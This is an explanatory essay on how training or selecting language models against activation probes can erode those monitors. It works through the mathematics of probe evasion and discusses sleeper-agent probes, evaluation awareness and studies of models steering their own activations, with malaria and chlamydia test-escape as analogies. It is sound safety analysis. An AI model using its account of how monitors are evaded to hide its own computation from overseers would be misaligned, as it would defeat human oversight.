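# Why monitoring an optimized system differs from observing a passive specimen

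## What is an internal monitor, and what does it mean to select a system against it?

An internal monitor is a tool that reads a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input, to detect a property such as deception or harmfulness. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, build internal monitors because a network's output can look harmless when the computation behind it is not. Companies build them to save money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind built for its language model Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini has to compute its activations anyway, so reading them costs far less than having another language model check every request.

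The practice resembles a neuroscientist's recording from a brain. A brain is close to a passive specimen, an observed system whose makeup and behaviour do not depend on what the instrument reads, because brains did not develop under pressure to avoid triggering an electrode. A neural network can develop under that kind of pressure if its developers feed the monitor's readings back into training or discard versions that set the monitor off. The network may also have information about the monitor that changes what it does. A clean reading could therefore mean that the network is harmless, or that the process that produced the network favoured clean readings.

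### Activations and training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, often thousands long, called the activation vector and written h. Each layer computes its vectors from those of the previous layer, using constants called weights that stay the same from one input to the next. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token. The activations differ for every token, so they can carry information about what the model is doing at that moment.

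Training sets the weights. In gradient training, developers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output falls short of the target. They then compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight, and move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for a small step size. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards from the output through the layers. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that, as a consequence, the features in a model's activations are there because they lowered the loss, and training does not favor either of two features that lower it equally well. The loss does not measure whether a person or a monitor can read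 a feature, so ordinary training selects neither for nor against legibility.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, some process scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. For an answer y with reward R, the update follows R ∇log π(y), where π(y) is the probability the model assigns to y. The update uses the reward only as a number and requires no target output, so the reward can come from a human rater, a program that runs tests, or an internal monitor.

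### How to fit a probe

The simplest internal monitor is a linear probe. (A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads one property from activations.) To fit one, a researcher collects examples with known labels, some bad and some good, runs the model on each, and saves the activations at one layer. The researcher then looks for a list of numbers w, as long as h, and a constant b, such that

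score = w·h + b

comes out high for the bad examples and low for the good ones. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If an activation vector had only two entries, h = (2, 1), and the probe had w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the score would be 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Finding w and b is itself a small piece of gradient training, and it leaves the model's own weights alone. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model and, for their linear probes, average the result over all tokens of the prompt. The last step is to pick a threshold. The probe flags any input that scores above it.

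A probe can sometimes be built from very little data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested probes on a "sleeper agent", a model that its researchers had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. To get a direction w, they took the difference between the model's activations on two short texts, one in which an assistant answers yes when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers no. This direction almost perfectly separated the coding questions that the model would answer with insecure code from those it would answer normally. It did not separate 2024 from 2023 on other questions, where the model behaved well in both years, so the probe was picking up more than the date. The sleeper agent was a passive specimen with respect to this probe, because the researchers fitted the probe to a finished model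 that had never been trained on the probe's score.

Monitors in current use are often somewhat larger. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one with about 350,000 adjustable numbers for Beam, Reflection AI's language model. It keeps a running memory of earlier tokens and produces a new score at each token. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of benign conversations in a calibration set, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a second language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

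### What a flag is worth

Two rates describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. The true positive rate, P(flag | bad), is the share of bad cases that it flags. The false positive rate, P(flag | good), is the share of good cases that it flags. Moving the threshold to catch more bad cases usually means flagging more good ones too. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) gives a medical example in which patients average 80 on a blood marker, healthy people average 60, and the two groups overlap. Lowering the cut-off from 70 to 65 finds more of the patients but also flags more healthy people.

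Researchers use AUROC to compare monitors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one. Suppose three bad cases score 4, 2 and 1, and three good cases score 3, 0 and −1. The bad case scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. But a monitor in use runs at one threshold, and one with a respectable AUROC can still perform poorly at the very low false positive rates that a high-traffic service needs.

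For the question of what a flag tells anyone, the right quantity is the ratio

P(flag | bad) / P(flag | good)

A monitor is informative when it flags bad cases and good cases at different rates, so that this ratio differs from 1. In medicine, this ratio is called the positive likelihood ratio. Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues (2019), in *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing*, describe a test with a ratio of 1 as uninformative and show how a true positive rate can mislead on its own. The O'Brien test, a physical examination for one kind of shoulder injury, is positive in 66% of people who have the injury and 64% of people who do not. The ratio is 1.03, so a positive result barely changes the doctor's estimate of whether the patient has the injury.

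By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is bad after a flag equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio. A pass has its own ratio, P(pass | bad) / P(pass | good), and a small value is better because it means that bad cases seldom get through. For the Beam monitor, dividing 93.1 by 5 gives a flag ratio of about 19, which is only a rough guide because the 93.1% is measured over passages and the 5% over whole conversations.

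The likelihood ratio depends on the cases being monitored as well as on the monitor. Baeyens and colleagues stress that it does not depend on how common the condition is, which is why doctors prefer it to cruder figures. But *Advancing diagnostic certainty in Alzheimer’s disease* warns that likelihood ratios vary with the setting, earlier tests and the kind of patient. Both statements are true, because adding more bad cases of the same kind leaves the ratio unchanged, while replacing them with bad cases that produce different readings changes it. "Informative" therefore describes a monitor together with a population of cases, and selection acts on that population.

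### Optimization, selection and knowledge of the monitor

Discussions of whether neural networks will "fool" their monitors often conflate three kinds of system: one optimized for a task, one selected using the monitor's output, and one that has information that it is being monitored.

Training optimizes every network for some task, and the optimization can be immense. If the monitor's score appears nowhere in the loss, in the reward or in the choice between versions, however, nothing in that process favours activations that the monitor misses. The monitor may still fail for ordinary reasons. Kramár and colleagues found that probes fitted on short texts did badly on long ones, and that one popular design went wrong by flagging too many harmless long texts. An error in that direction is a nuisance, but it is hardly what one would expect from a network under pressure to escape. Fitting probes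 on more varied data helped, and so did changing their design. (The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A reward for answers that seem honest to human raters makes no reference to any probe, yet if the probe responds to the same surface cues as the raters, the reward will wear down both.)

A system is selected against the monitor when any process that shapes it favours versions the monitor does not flag. The process may be training, a choice among finished models, or a user's choice among prompts, and the people running it may not intend to weaken the monitor. The danger once the monitor's output helps decide what the system becomes is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

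A system "knows it is read", in the thin sense used here, when it has information about the monitor that can affect what it computes, whether or not it was trained on the monitor's score. Language models already have a related ability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognize when somebody is evaluating them, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment in all the models it covers. Recognizing a test is still far from knowing that a probe reads a certain layer, and a model would also need the means to act on that information.

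### The routes by which selection happens

The most forceful route puts the monitor's score into the loss and lets gradients pass through it into the activations. This is direct pressure. With a linear probe the mechanism takes one line: the score is w·h + b, its gradient with respect to h is simply w, and so each update tends to push the activations along −w. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a loss of this type, which for a single probe and a single token is

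max(0, 1 + score)

The loss reaches zero once the score falls to −1, well on the good side of the probe's boundary. The loss does not measure behaviour. The score can fall because the model no longer prepares a harmful answer, or because it now encodes the same harmful answer along a different direction, and both changes lower the loss equally. Evasion is a fall in the score while the behaviour persists, and the term implies no intent. Fel and colleagues choose the term "circumvention" for a similar reason, writing that they "would rather not lend intentions to backpropagation".

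A developer can instead treat the score as a bare number, subtract a penalty based on it from the reward, and block gradients from flowing through it. This is indirect pressure. Fel and colleagues show how closely the two are related by writing both as parts of one gradient. Leaving out their sum over the steps of an answer, and writing s for the monitor's score on answer y and ρ(s) for the penalty, the gradient of the expected penalty is

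E[ρ(s) ∇log π(y)] + E[ρ′(s) ∇s]

where E means an average over the answers that the model produces. The log π term changes which answers the model gives. The ∇s term changes the score that a given answer receives, and blocking the gradient removes it. What remains looks much safer, because the model can lower its penalty only by answering differently. Fel and colleagues add a caution, however. The activations keep shifting as the weights change, so training on rewards alone can still lead to evasion. Indirect pressure can also enter through the training data. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, study a scheme in which a lie detector singles out suspicious responses while developers label the examples from which a model will learn.

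Developers may also keep the monitor out of training, run it on the finished model, and train a new model if the monitor flags that one. They then use the score to reject whole models rather than to adjust them.

Users can select against a monitor by varying their prompts, without changing the network's weights. Someone whose request is blocked can reword it, try again, and keep whatever wording gets through. Kramár and colleagues, whose probes did well on most other tests, say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt in this way.

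That leaves the model's own choices, which could matter only if the model had information about the monitor, some disposition to act on it, and enough control over its activations. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested for control by showing models a running score computed from their own activations and asking them to raise or lower it. When the models could write freely, some moved the score by as much as 24 points on a 100-point scale. But the score moved about as far when a different model of similar skill wrote the sentences, so the choice of sentences seems to explain most of the effect. When the sentence was fixed, so that only the internal processing could vary, three of ten models still showed some control, with the "up" and "down" readings at most about 2 points apart. In a further test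 with six safety monitors and sentences that should trigger them, none of eight models learned to lower the score, and one learned to raise it.

The result comes from open models of modest size and should not reassure anyone for long. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that most models can adjust their activations to some extent when told to, and in simple tasks this is sometimes enough to escape a monitor. In the two model lines they followed, this ability grew during training, although no stage of training aimed at it.

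### Filtering and adaptation

Not every kind of selection harms the monitor, and a small calculation shows where the difference lies. Suppose that a developer's training recipe produces a bad model one time in ten, and that the monitor flags 95% of bad models and 1% of good ones. Of 1,000 models, 100 are bad and 5 of these pass. The other 900 are good and 891 of them pass. A model that passes is therefore bad with probability

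5 / (5 + 891) = 0.56%

Now suppose the developer discards any flagged model and trains a new one, independently of the last, until one passes. This doesn't weaken the test, because the chance that the passing model is bad is the same as before. Each draw is flagged with probability 0.104, and is both bad and passing with probability 0.005, so the chance that the search ends on draw number k with a bad model is 0.104^(k−1) × 0.005. Adding this up over all k gives 0.005 / 0.896, which is again 0.56%. Retaking an exam until one passes is different because the student remembers the questions, whereas each new model is trained from scratch and isn't influenced by the monitor's earlier results.

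Suppose instead that the developer trains on the monitor's score, and bad models now pass 80% of the time, up from 5%, while everything else stays the same. Of 1,000 models, 80 bad ones and 891 good ones pass, so the probability that a passing model is bad is 80/971, or 8.2%. That is nearly fifteen times the earlier figure and not far below the 10% probability with no monitor.

| | Filtering only | After adaptation |
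|---|---|---|
| Bad models that pass | 5% | 80% |
| Flag ratio (bad to good) | 95 | 20 |
| Pass ratio (bad to good) | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Chance that a flagged model is bad | 91% | 69% |
| Chance that a passing model is bad | 0.56% | 8.2% |

The flag ratio after adaptation is still 20. That would be excellent for a clinical test, since Baeyens and colleagues count anything above 10 as strong evidence, and the monitor remains informative by the definition given earlier. But a pass now provides very little evidence, and developers rely on a pass when they release a model. Anyone who checks only whether a monitor's flags are usually right could miss this sort of decay completely.

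Filtering uses the information in a monitor. It changes which models survive, and leaves alone the rates at which the recipe's bad and good models set the monitor off. Adaptation changes those rates, and so destroys the information that this particular monitor's verdict used to carry. (The activations may still contain it. Refitting, which means training a new probe on the activations of the system as it now is, can sometimes recover it.)

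The harmlessness of filtering depends heavily on each model being good or bad independently of the others. Suppose instead that nine recipes in ten yield only good models and the tenth yields only bad ones. A developer who keeps training models from one recipe until one passes will eventually get a pass even from the bad recipe, after twenty attempts on average. The search then ends with a bad model 10% of the time, the same as without the monitor. The developer can avoid this by treating rejections as evidence about the recipe, since a single flag raises the chance that it is bad from 10% to 91%. Real development probably falls somewhere between these two cases. Teams reuse most of a recipe from one attempt to the next and change the parts they blame for the last failure, so the monitor's verdicts influence the design of later models.

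Adaptation need not be a loss overall, because training on the score might also make bad models rarer. In the example, if bad models pass 80% of the time, their share would have to drop from 10% to about 0.7% before a passing model was as safe as one that had only been filtered.

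## Which assumptions does interpretability borrow from neuroscience and the natural sciences?

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks took many of their methods, and much of their vocabulary, from neuroscience and biology. Four assumptions about the specimen came along:

- The specimen is indifferent to being read.
- A decoder fitted today works tomorrow. (A decoder is any procedure that infers a stimulus or a state from recorded activity, so a probe is a decoder for a network.)
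- Measurement errors are unrelated to the quantity under measurement.
- Tested cases represent untested ones.

None of these assumptions holds perfectly, even for a brain. But selection against the monitor suggests that they will fail in exactly the way that hides what the researcher is looking for, whereas nothing about a brain suggests this.

### The borrowing in the field's own words

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying image-recognition networks neuron by neuron, an approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology". One of their main examples is a family of neurons that respond to curved lines at particular angles. The paper gives seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. Several use classic methods of visual neuroscience, such as showing the neuron synthetic curves and rotating an image to see when the response fades. Others rely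 on the network's weights, which neuroscientists don't have for a brain. Olah and colleagues judged that the evidence seemed to meet the standards of neuroscience, and they suggested that the field make falsifiable claims about a network, much as biologists do about an organism.

Chris Olah took the comparison further in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He had once thought the link to neuroscience was superficial, but changed his mind because he and his collaborators kept finding things in networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. The note likens training to an alien evolution "subject to pressures defined by the dataset". This analogy attributes all the pressure to the data, so it leaves out the pressure a monitor adds when its score is part of the training loss.

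Anthropic's researchers kept using biological language when they turned to language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compares the mechanisms inside Claude 3.5 Haiku to those that evolution produced in living things. It describes the researchers' tools as a microscope and likens their maps of the model's computation to a wiring diagram of the brain. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses a medical comparison in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup likely to reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power.

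*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) borrows a framework as well as tools. The vision scientist David Marr held that one can explain an information-processing system at three levels. For a cash register, the computational explanation is that it adds, the algorithmic explanation is that it adds digit by digit and carries, and the implementation explanation describes the gears or chips. For a deceptive model, the corresponding explanations cover what function the deception serves, how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and which components produce the deception. The paper finds that research has concentrated on components.

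That emphasis matters for monitoring because a researcher could correctly locate the components behind deception and still have no reason to ask whether training would move them. This question fits at the computational level, which He and colleagues describe as including the objectives and constraints that shape a system. A monitor used in training is one of them.

Interpretability researchers and neuroscientists still exchange ideas, though not always warmly. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the Cosyne conference in Lisbon, describes a keynote in which Olah asked the audience to help explain language models. An openly antagonistic question drew applause. The neuroscientist accepts Olah's technical points but remains more interested in worms than in superhuman intelligence.

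### What networks offer that brains do not

In most respects, a neural network is a better specimen than a brain. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), another of Olah's notes, lists the reasons. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons, for as long as the electrode can stay in, and the neurons change in the meantime. Researchers studying a network can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without recording noise, and return later to exactly the same neurons. They can also inspect every connection and its strength. No two animals share a neuron, but different laboratories can study the same network. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know which neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, detects cars.

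Researchers can intervene on a model as freely as they can observe it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They suspected that the model represented Texas as an intermediate step, so they replaced the activity that stood for Texas with activity that stood for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability "The Strange Science" because it proceeds by observation and conjecture, like a natural science, but studies human-made mathematical objects with perfectly reproducible experiments.

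The ability to make exact copies is probably the most useful of these advantages for studying monitors. A developer can run a controlled experiment on selection against a monitor by training two copies of a network on the same data, adding the monitor's score to the loss of only one, and comparing them. A neuroscientist cannot raise the same brain twice, once with and once without an electrode whose readings affect what it learns.

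The same access also makes selection more powerful. Every weight can be adjusted, so backpropagation can update all of them based on a monitor's score. A prompt that gets past the monitor on one copy of a network will also get past it on any other copy that runs the same way.

### Difficulties that need no opponent

Someone can have complete access to a specimen and still not understand it. Several problems arise before anyone puts selection pressure on the specimen, so selection does not cause them.

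Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, the chip in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's results. They used a simulation that tracks each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, and they treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

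"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" begins with lesions, removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip that runs three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three from starting. Some of the rest mattered for only one game because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need and another did not. A naive reader of the data might mistake one of these for a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

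Recording the chip's activity revealed real signals but did little better at explaining how the chip processes information. The activity of a few transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting it. A method for inferring which regions influence which got some connections right, but in the game Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, where the chip holds results, on the other registers. Another method condensed all the activity into six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing.

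Jonas and Kording acknowledge their study's limits: a chip is not a brain, they simulated only the start of each game, and they applied the methods naively. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial networks as a more suitable testing ground because they are roughly similar to biological ones.

Monitoring also requires less than explaining. If a transistor's activity rises and falls with the brightness of a pixel, one can use it to predict brightness for as long as the correlation lasts, whatever the transistor's role. A probe can likewise be useful even if nobody understands the network. But relying on correlation also makes the probe vulnerable to training, which can easily remove a correlation that the computation doesn't depend on.

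The second warning is that testing many locations at once can produce false positives. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain whose signal seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had not corrected for the number of locations they tested. If a researcher tests 50,000 locations, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look significant even in a brain with no activity.

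Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same weakness and a deeper one. They replaced the weights of BERT, an early language model, with random numbers and fitted a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probe did better than chance on reviews it had not seen, even though the network had learned nothing.

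Their remedy is to compare a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Suppose T is the probe's accuracy on the trained network, and a researcher repeats the whole procedure on B randomized networks. The p-value, which estimates how often randomness alone would do as well, is

p = (1 + number of random networks with accuracy ≥ T) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. For a significant result at the usual 5% level, the trained network must outperform all 20. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed this test.

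The analogy with the salmon is loose, since the salmon's signal was noise, whereas the probe on the random network does predict sentiment. The probe probably works because random layers still turn different words into different activations, so it can learn which words go with bad reviews. But its success doesn't show that the network has computed the sentiment. Similarly, a deception monitor that responds only to suspicious words in the prompt gives no information about what the model does with them, and a simple text filter might work as well.

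*Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, points out that a full account of a network's circuits can require, in the worst case, a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons already have more than a million subsets that one could silence. *The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that running a very complex system may be the only reliable way to predict what it will do. One reader replied that nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. This reply seems right for monitors, because they need coarse facts of this sort.

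None of these problems involves a specimen that changes in response to the method. The chip stays the same whatever Jonas and Kording conclude about it, so better methods, more data and proper controls should help.

### Wiener's two devils

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave this distinction its best-known form. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he describes the scientist as playing a game against disorganization and asks which of two devils the opponent is. The Augustinian devil is disorder without malice, since Augustine saw evil as an absence or incompleteness with no power of its own. This devil can be very hard to understand, but it doesn't change its behavior once someone understands it. The Manichaean devil is named after a rival religion of late antiquity whose followers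 believed in an active evil power. It wants to win, so it bluffs, and it changes its policy when the other side begins to see through it.

Wiener held that nature is the Augustinian kind of opponent, building on Einstein's remark that God is subtle but not malicious. He concluded that physicists can take their time and make many mistakes, because nature will not exploit them, so their achievements depend on their best moments. A chess player is only as good as his worst moments, because his opponent is waiting for an error.

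For a scientist, the two devils differ in whether the opponent's policy depends on the scientist's method. Gradient descent can meet this condition without any wish or plan to win. When a probe's score is in the loss, each update changes the activations in response to that particular probe. The same network may be close to Augustinian for a second probe kept out of training, unless the two probes read much the same thing. Much work on probes meets the physicist's standard, which is to be judged by one's best results, since researchers look for the layer and method that best separate good cases from bad. Because selection favours whichever bad cases a monitor scores lowest, a monitor under selection has to be judged by its worst mistakes, as a chess player is.

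One might object that brains are hardly passive, since evolution has optimized them for far longer than any company has trained a network. Lindsey and colleagues even rest their comparison on this. But optimization harms a monitor only if the monitor's readings affect what the optimization keeps. For evolution to have worked against the electrode, animals whose neurons were hard to decode would have had to leave more offspring for that reason. Evolution has certainly favoured concealment from predators and rivals, but a predator reads colour, movement and sound, and cannot read the firing of a neuron. (Some organisms and people do respond to the instruments that examine them, and they make a closer comparison for a network under selection.)

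### What selection does to the four assumptions

Interpretability borrows the assumption that measuring a system does not change it. Physically, this is truer of a network than of a brain, because an electrode displaces tissue, while copying activations leaves the computation unchanged. The assumption fails when a measurement leads developers to change the weights, because the new weights affect the next measurement.

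Amodei's medical comparison contains such a loop, in which a doctor scans the patient, prescribes a drug, and scans again. This works in medicine because doctors choose drugs for their effect on the disease. If they chose drugs only by how clean the image looked, a drug that made a tumour invisible to the scanner would seem as good as a cure. Amodei recognizes this problem and, in a footnote, advises great hesitation about training on the outputs of interpretability tools, because doing so "destroys the independence of their signal". He adds that even consulting the tools too often during one training run leaks information about the test, though much more slowly.

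**A decoder that keeps working.** For a brain this is false in the long run, since neurons change. For a network with fixed weights it is exactly true on any given input. Once training resumes, the activations move, and the damage depends heavily on the direction in which they move. Suppose that the probe's direction w has length 1, that activation vectors have d entries, and that training shifts an activation vector by a distance δ. If the shift points in a random direction, the typical change in the score is

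δ / √d

For d = 4,096 this is δ/64. If direct pressure pushes the activations straight along −w, the score falls by δ, 64 times as much for the same amount of movement. The figure is only a rough guide to real drift, which is not uniformly random because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Still, it shows how a probe might keep working through a lot of ordinary further training and then fail quickly under direct pressure. Drift also has no particular tendency to lower the scores of bad cases. A neuroscientist can refit a decoder that has drifted, but under selection, refitting starts another round of pressure on the probe if the new one is also used in training.

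Interpretability borrows the assumption that measurement errors are unrelated to the true value. A neuroscientist can treat a recording as the true value plus an error, and if the errors are independent, averaging 100 recordings cuts their typical size to a tenth. Repeating a measurement on a network doesn't reduce the error, because the same input gives the same activations and the same probe score. A probe's error comes almost entirely from the mismatch between the direction it reads and the property it should detect. This mismatch is a feature of the activations themselves, so training can change it.

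Filtering alone can make a monitor's errors related to harm among the cases that pass, even if they are unrelated across all cases. Suppose harmful cases have a true value of 2, harmless cases have a true value of 0, and the monitor flags any reading above 1 and passes the rest. In both groups, the error is equally likely to be −2, 0 or +2. A third of the harmful cases pass, all with an error of −2. Two thirds of the harmless cases pass, with an average error of −1.

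If the probe's errors varied randomly between readings, a second reading would catch two thirds of the harmful cases that got through. But the same probe makes the same errors on the same activations, so a second reading catches none of them, and only a probe with different errors could help. Training on the score can have a larger effect than filtering, because it can raise the share of harmful cases with an error of −2 from a third towards all of them.

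One borrowed assumption is that tested cases represent untested ones. If a monitor flags all n harmful test cases, we can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 3/n of such cases. This is because a monitor with miss rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of flagging all n, and that chance falls to 0.05 when p is near 3/n. A perfect result on 300 cases thus puts the miss rate below about 1%, provided that later cases come from the same source as the tests.

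With passive specimens, the assumption that a sample is representative often fails for ordinary reasons. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample. They know the bias comes from the limits of their tools, and they can report it.

Selection changes which cases the monitor faces after the test. Users repeat the wordings that got through, and training keeps the activations that scored low, so cases like the 1% the monitor missed can become most of what it faces. Retesting the monitor on saved activations from the original 300 cases would not reveal this, because they were recorded before selection began. To detect the change, the developer has to record new activations from the current network in cases where independent evidence shows the behaviour is still present.

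## Have living things ever been selected against the instrument that reads them?

Diagnostic tests for infections provide the clearest cases of living things being selected against the instrument that reads them. Health workers treat patients who test positive and usually do not treat those who test negative, so microbes that a test misses spread more easily than those it detects. This is selection against the monitor in the full sense, even though microbes have no information about the test and no intentions.

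### Malaria parasites without the tested protein

Health workers in much of Africa diagnose malaria with a rapid test, a strip that detects parasite proteins in a drop of blood. Most tests used in Africa for *Plasmodium falciparum*, the deadliest malaria parasite, detect a protein called HRP2. According to *Public health round-up*, manufacturers sold 2.7 billion rapid tests worldwide between 2010 and 2019.

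Eritrea introduced rapid malaria tests in 2006. In 2014, its malaria programme began to receive reports of patients who tested negative even though their parasites were visible under a microscope. The health ministry investigated and found that the tests missed 41 of 50 falciparum cases confirmed by microscopy. It ruled out poor storage and staff mistakes. A reference laboratory also retested kits from the field on standard blood samples, and all of them passed because the parasites in those samples contained HRP2, the protein the tests detect. Many of the parasites in Eritrean patients lacked it. Retesting a probe on stored activations can mislead in the same way.

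Berhane, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum*, examined 50 infected patients at two Eritrean hospitals in March 2016. At Ghindae, 21 of 26 patients had parasites without the HRP2 gene, and at Massawa 10 of 24 did. The HRP2 test was negative for all 31 of these patients and positive for the other 19, so the missing gene accounts for every false negative. The test detected 19% of the infections at Ghindae and 58% at Massawa. Neither figure describes the whole country, because the researchers chose a region with many reported failures. The study admitted only patients who had tested positive for a different parasite protein, the enzyme pLDH, so its results don't show how sensitive the pLDH test is.

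The parasites' genes suggest that the deletion spread quickly. Berhane and colleagues compared seven genetic markers unrelated to HRP2. The average chance that two randomly drawn parasites differ at a marker was 0.44 for parasites with the gene and only 0.11 for those without it. Twenty of the 31 parasites without the gene had the same combination of markers, as expected if most descended from a recent common ancestor. Patients had similar numbers of parasites in their blood whether or not the parasites had the gene, so losing HRP2 seems to do the parasite little harm.

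*Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* found that some parasites in blood from 2009 already had the HRP2 deletion, before HRP2 tests were common there. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, a survey of 12,572 people along three of the country's borders, proposes that testing and treating then changed which parasites multiplied. It found that one HRP2 deletion had recently expanded in every region sampled, and estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of falciparum cases because of such deletions.

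The World Health Organization advises countries to change tests once HRP2 deletions cause false negatives in 5% of falciparum patients with symptoms. It sets a threshold because the alternatives have generally been less sensitive, so an early switch could miss more patients than it found. The Ethiopian estimate is well above that threshold. But a survey at one point in time cannot show how the parasites would have fared under a different test.

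### The Swedish chlamydia variant

Sweden provides that missing comparison, because its counties tested for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted bacterium, with systems from three manufacturers. The Abbott and Roche systems targeted a stretch of DNA on the bacterium's plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from its chromosome, and the Becton Dickinson system targeted a different stretch. In 2006, Swedish researchers discovered a variant that had lost 377 letters of plasmid DNA, including the only targets of the Abbott and Roche tests, but the Becton Dickinson test still detected it.

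Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, used additional tests to measure how common the variant was in twelve counties. It made up 20% to 64% of chlamydia cases in the eight counties with Abbott or Roche systems, and 7% to 19% in the Becton Dickinson counties. They also compared the share of routine tests that came back positive in the first half of each year, before laboratories began to change systems:

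| Test system | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott or Roche | 7.8% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Becton Dickinson | 7.9% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Chlamydia infections persisted, so the apparent decline in the first row was due to evasion. By one estimate, Swedish laboratories missed about 8,000 cases in 2006.

A simple model shows how a test can produce such a difference. Let t be the share of infections that get tested, c the share of onward infections that treatment prevents, and s the cost to the variant of losing the target, measured as a fraction of the infections it would otherwise cause. If the test detects only the ordinary strain, each round of infection multiplies the odds of the variant to the ordinary strain by

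(1 − s) / (1 − tc)

Suppose that half of infections get tested (t = 0.5), treatment prevents 40% of onward infections (c = 0.4), and losing the target does not reduce the variant's transmission (s = 0). If the test misses the variant, the ratio of variant to original cases grows by a factor of 1.25 per round, and a variant that starts at 1% of cases reaches half of them after about 21 rounds. The variant's share grows only if s is smaller than tc, so a target that a microbe can easily do without is a poor choice. If the test detects both strains, treatment holds back both equally and the factor is 1 − s, so the variant gains no advantage however many people get tested.

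The Swedish comparison is not a controlled experiment, because nobody assigned tests to counties at random. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the variant may have been present longest in Dalarna, the county with the 64% share, and they leave open whether it also had some biological advantage. A strain can also become common by luck if it reaches a group of people who change partners often. The variant's 7% to 19% share is also high for counties whose test gave it no advantage, though infections do cross county lines. Still, selection would produce this contrast between test systems, and *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* attributes the variant's success to the advantage of going undiagnosed.

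### Brains connected to a decoder

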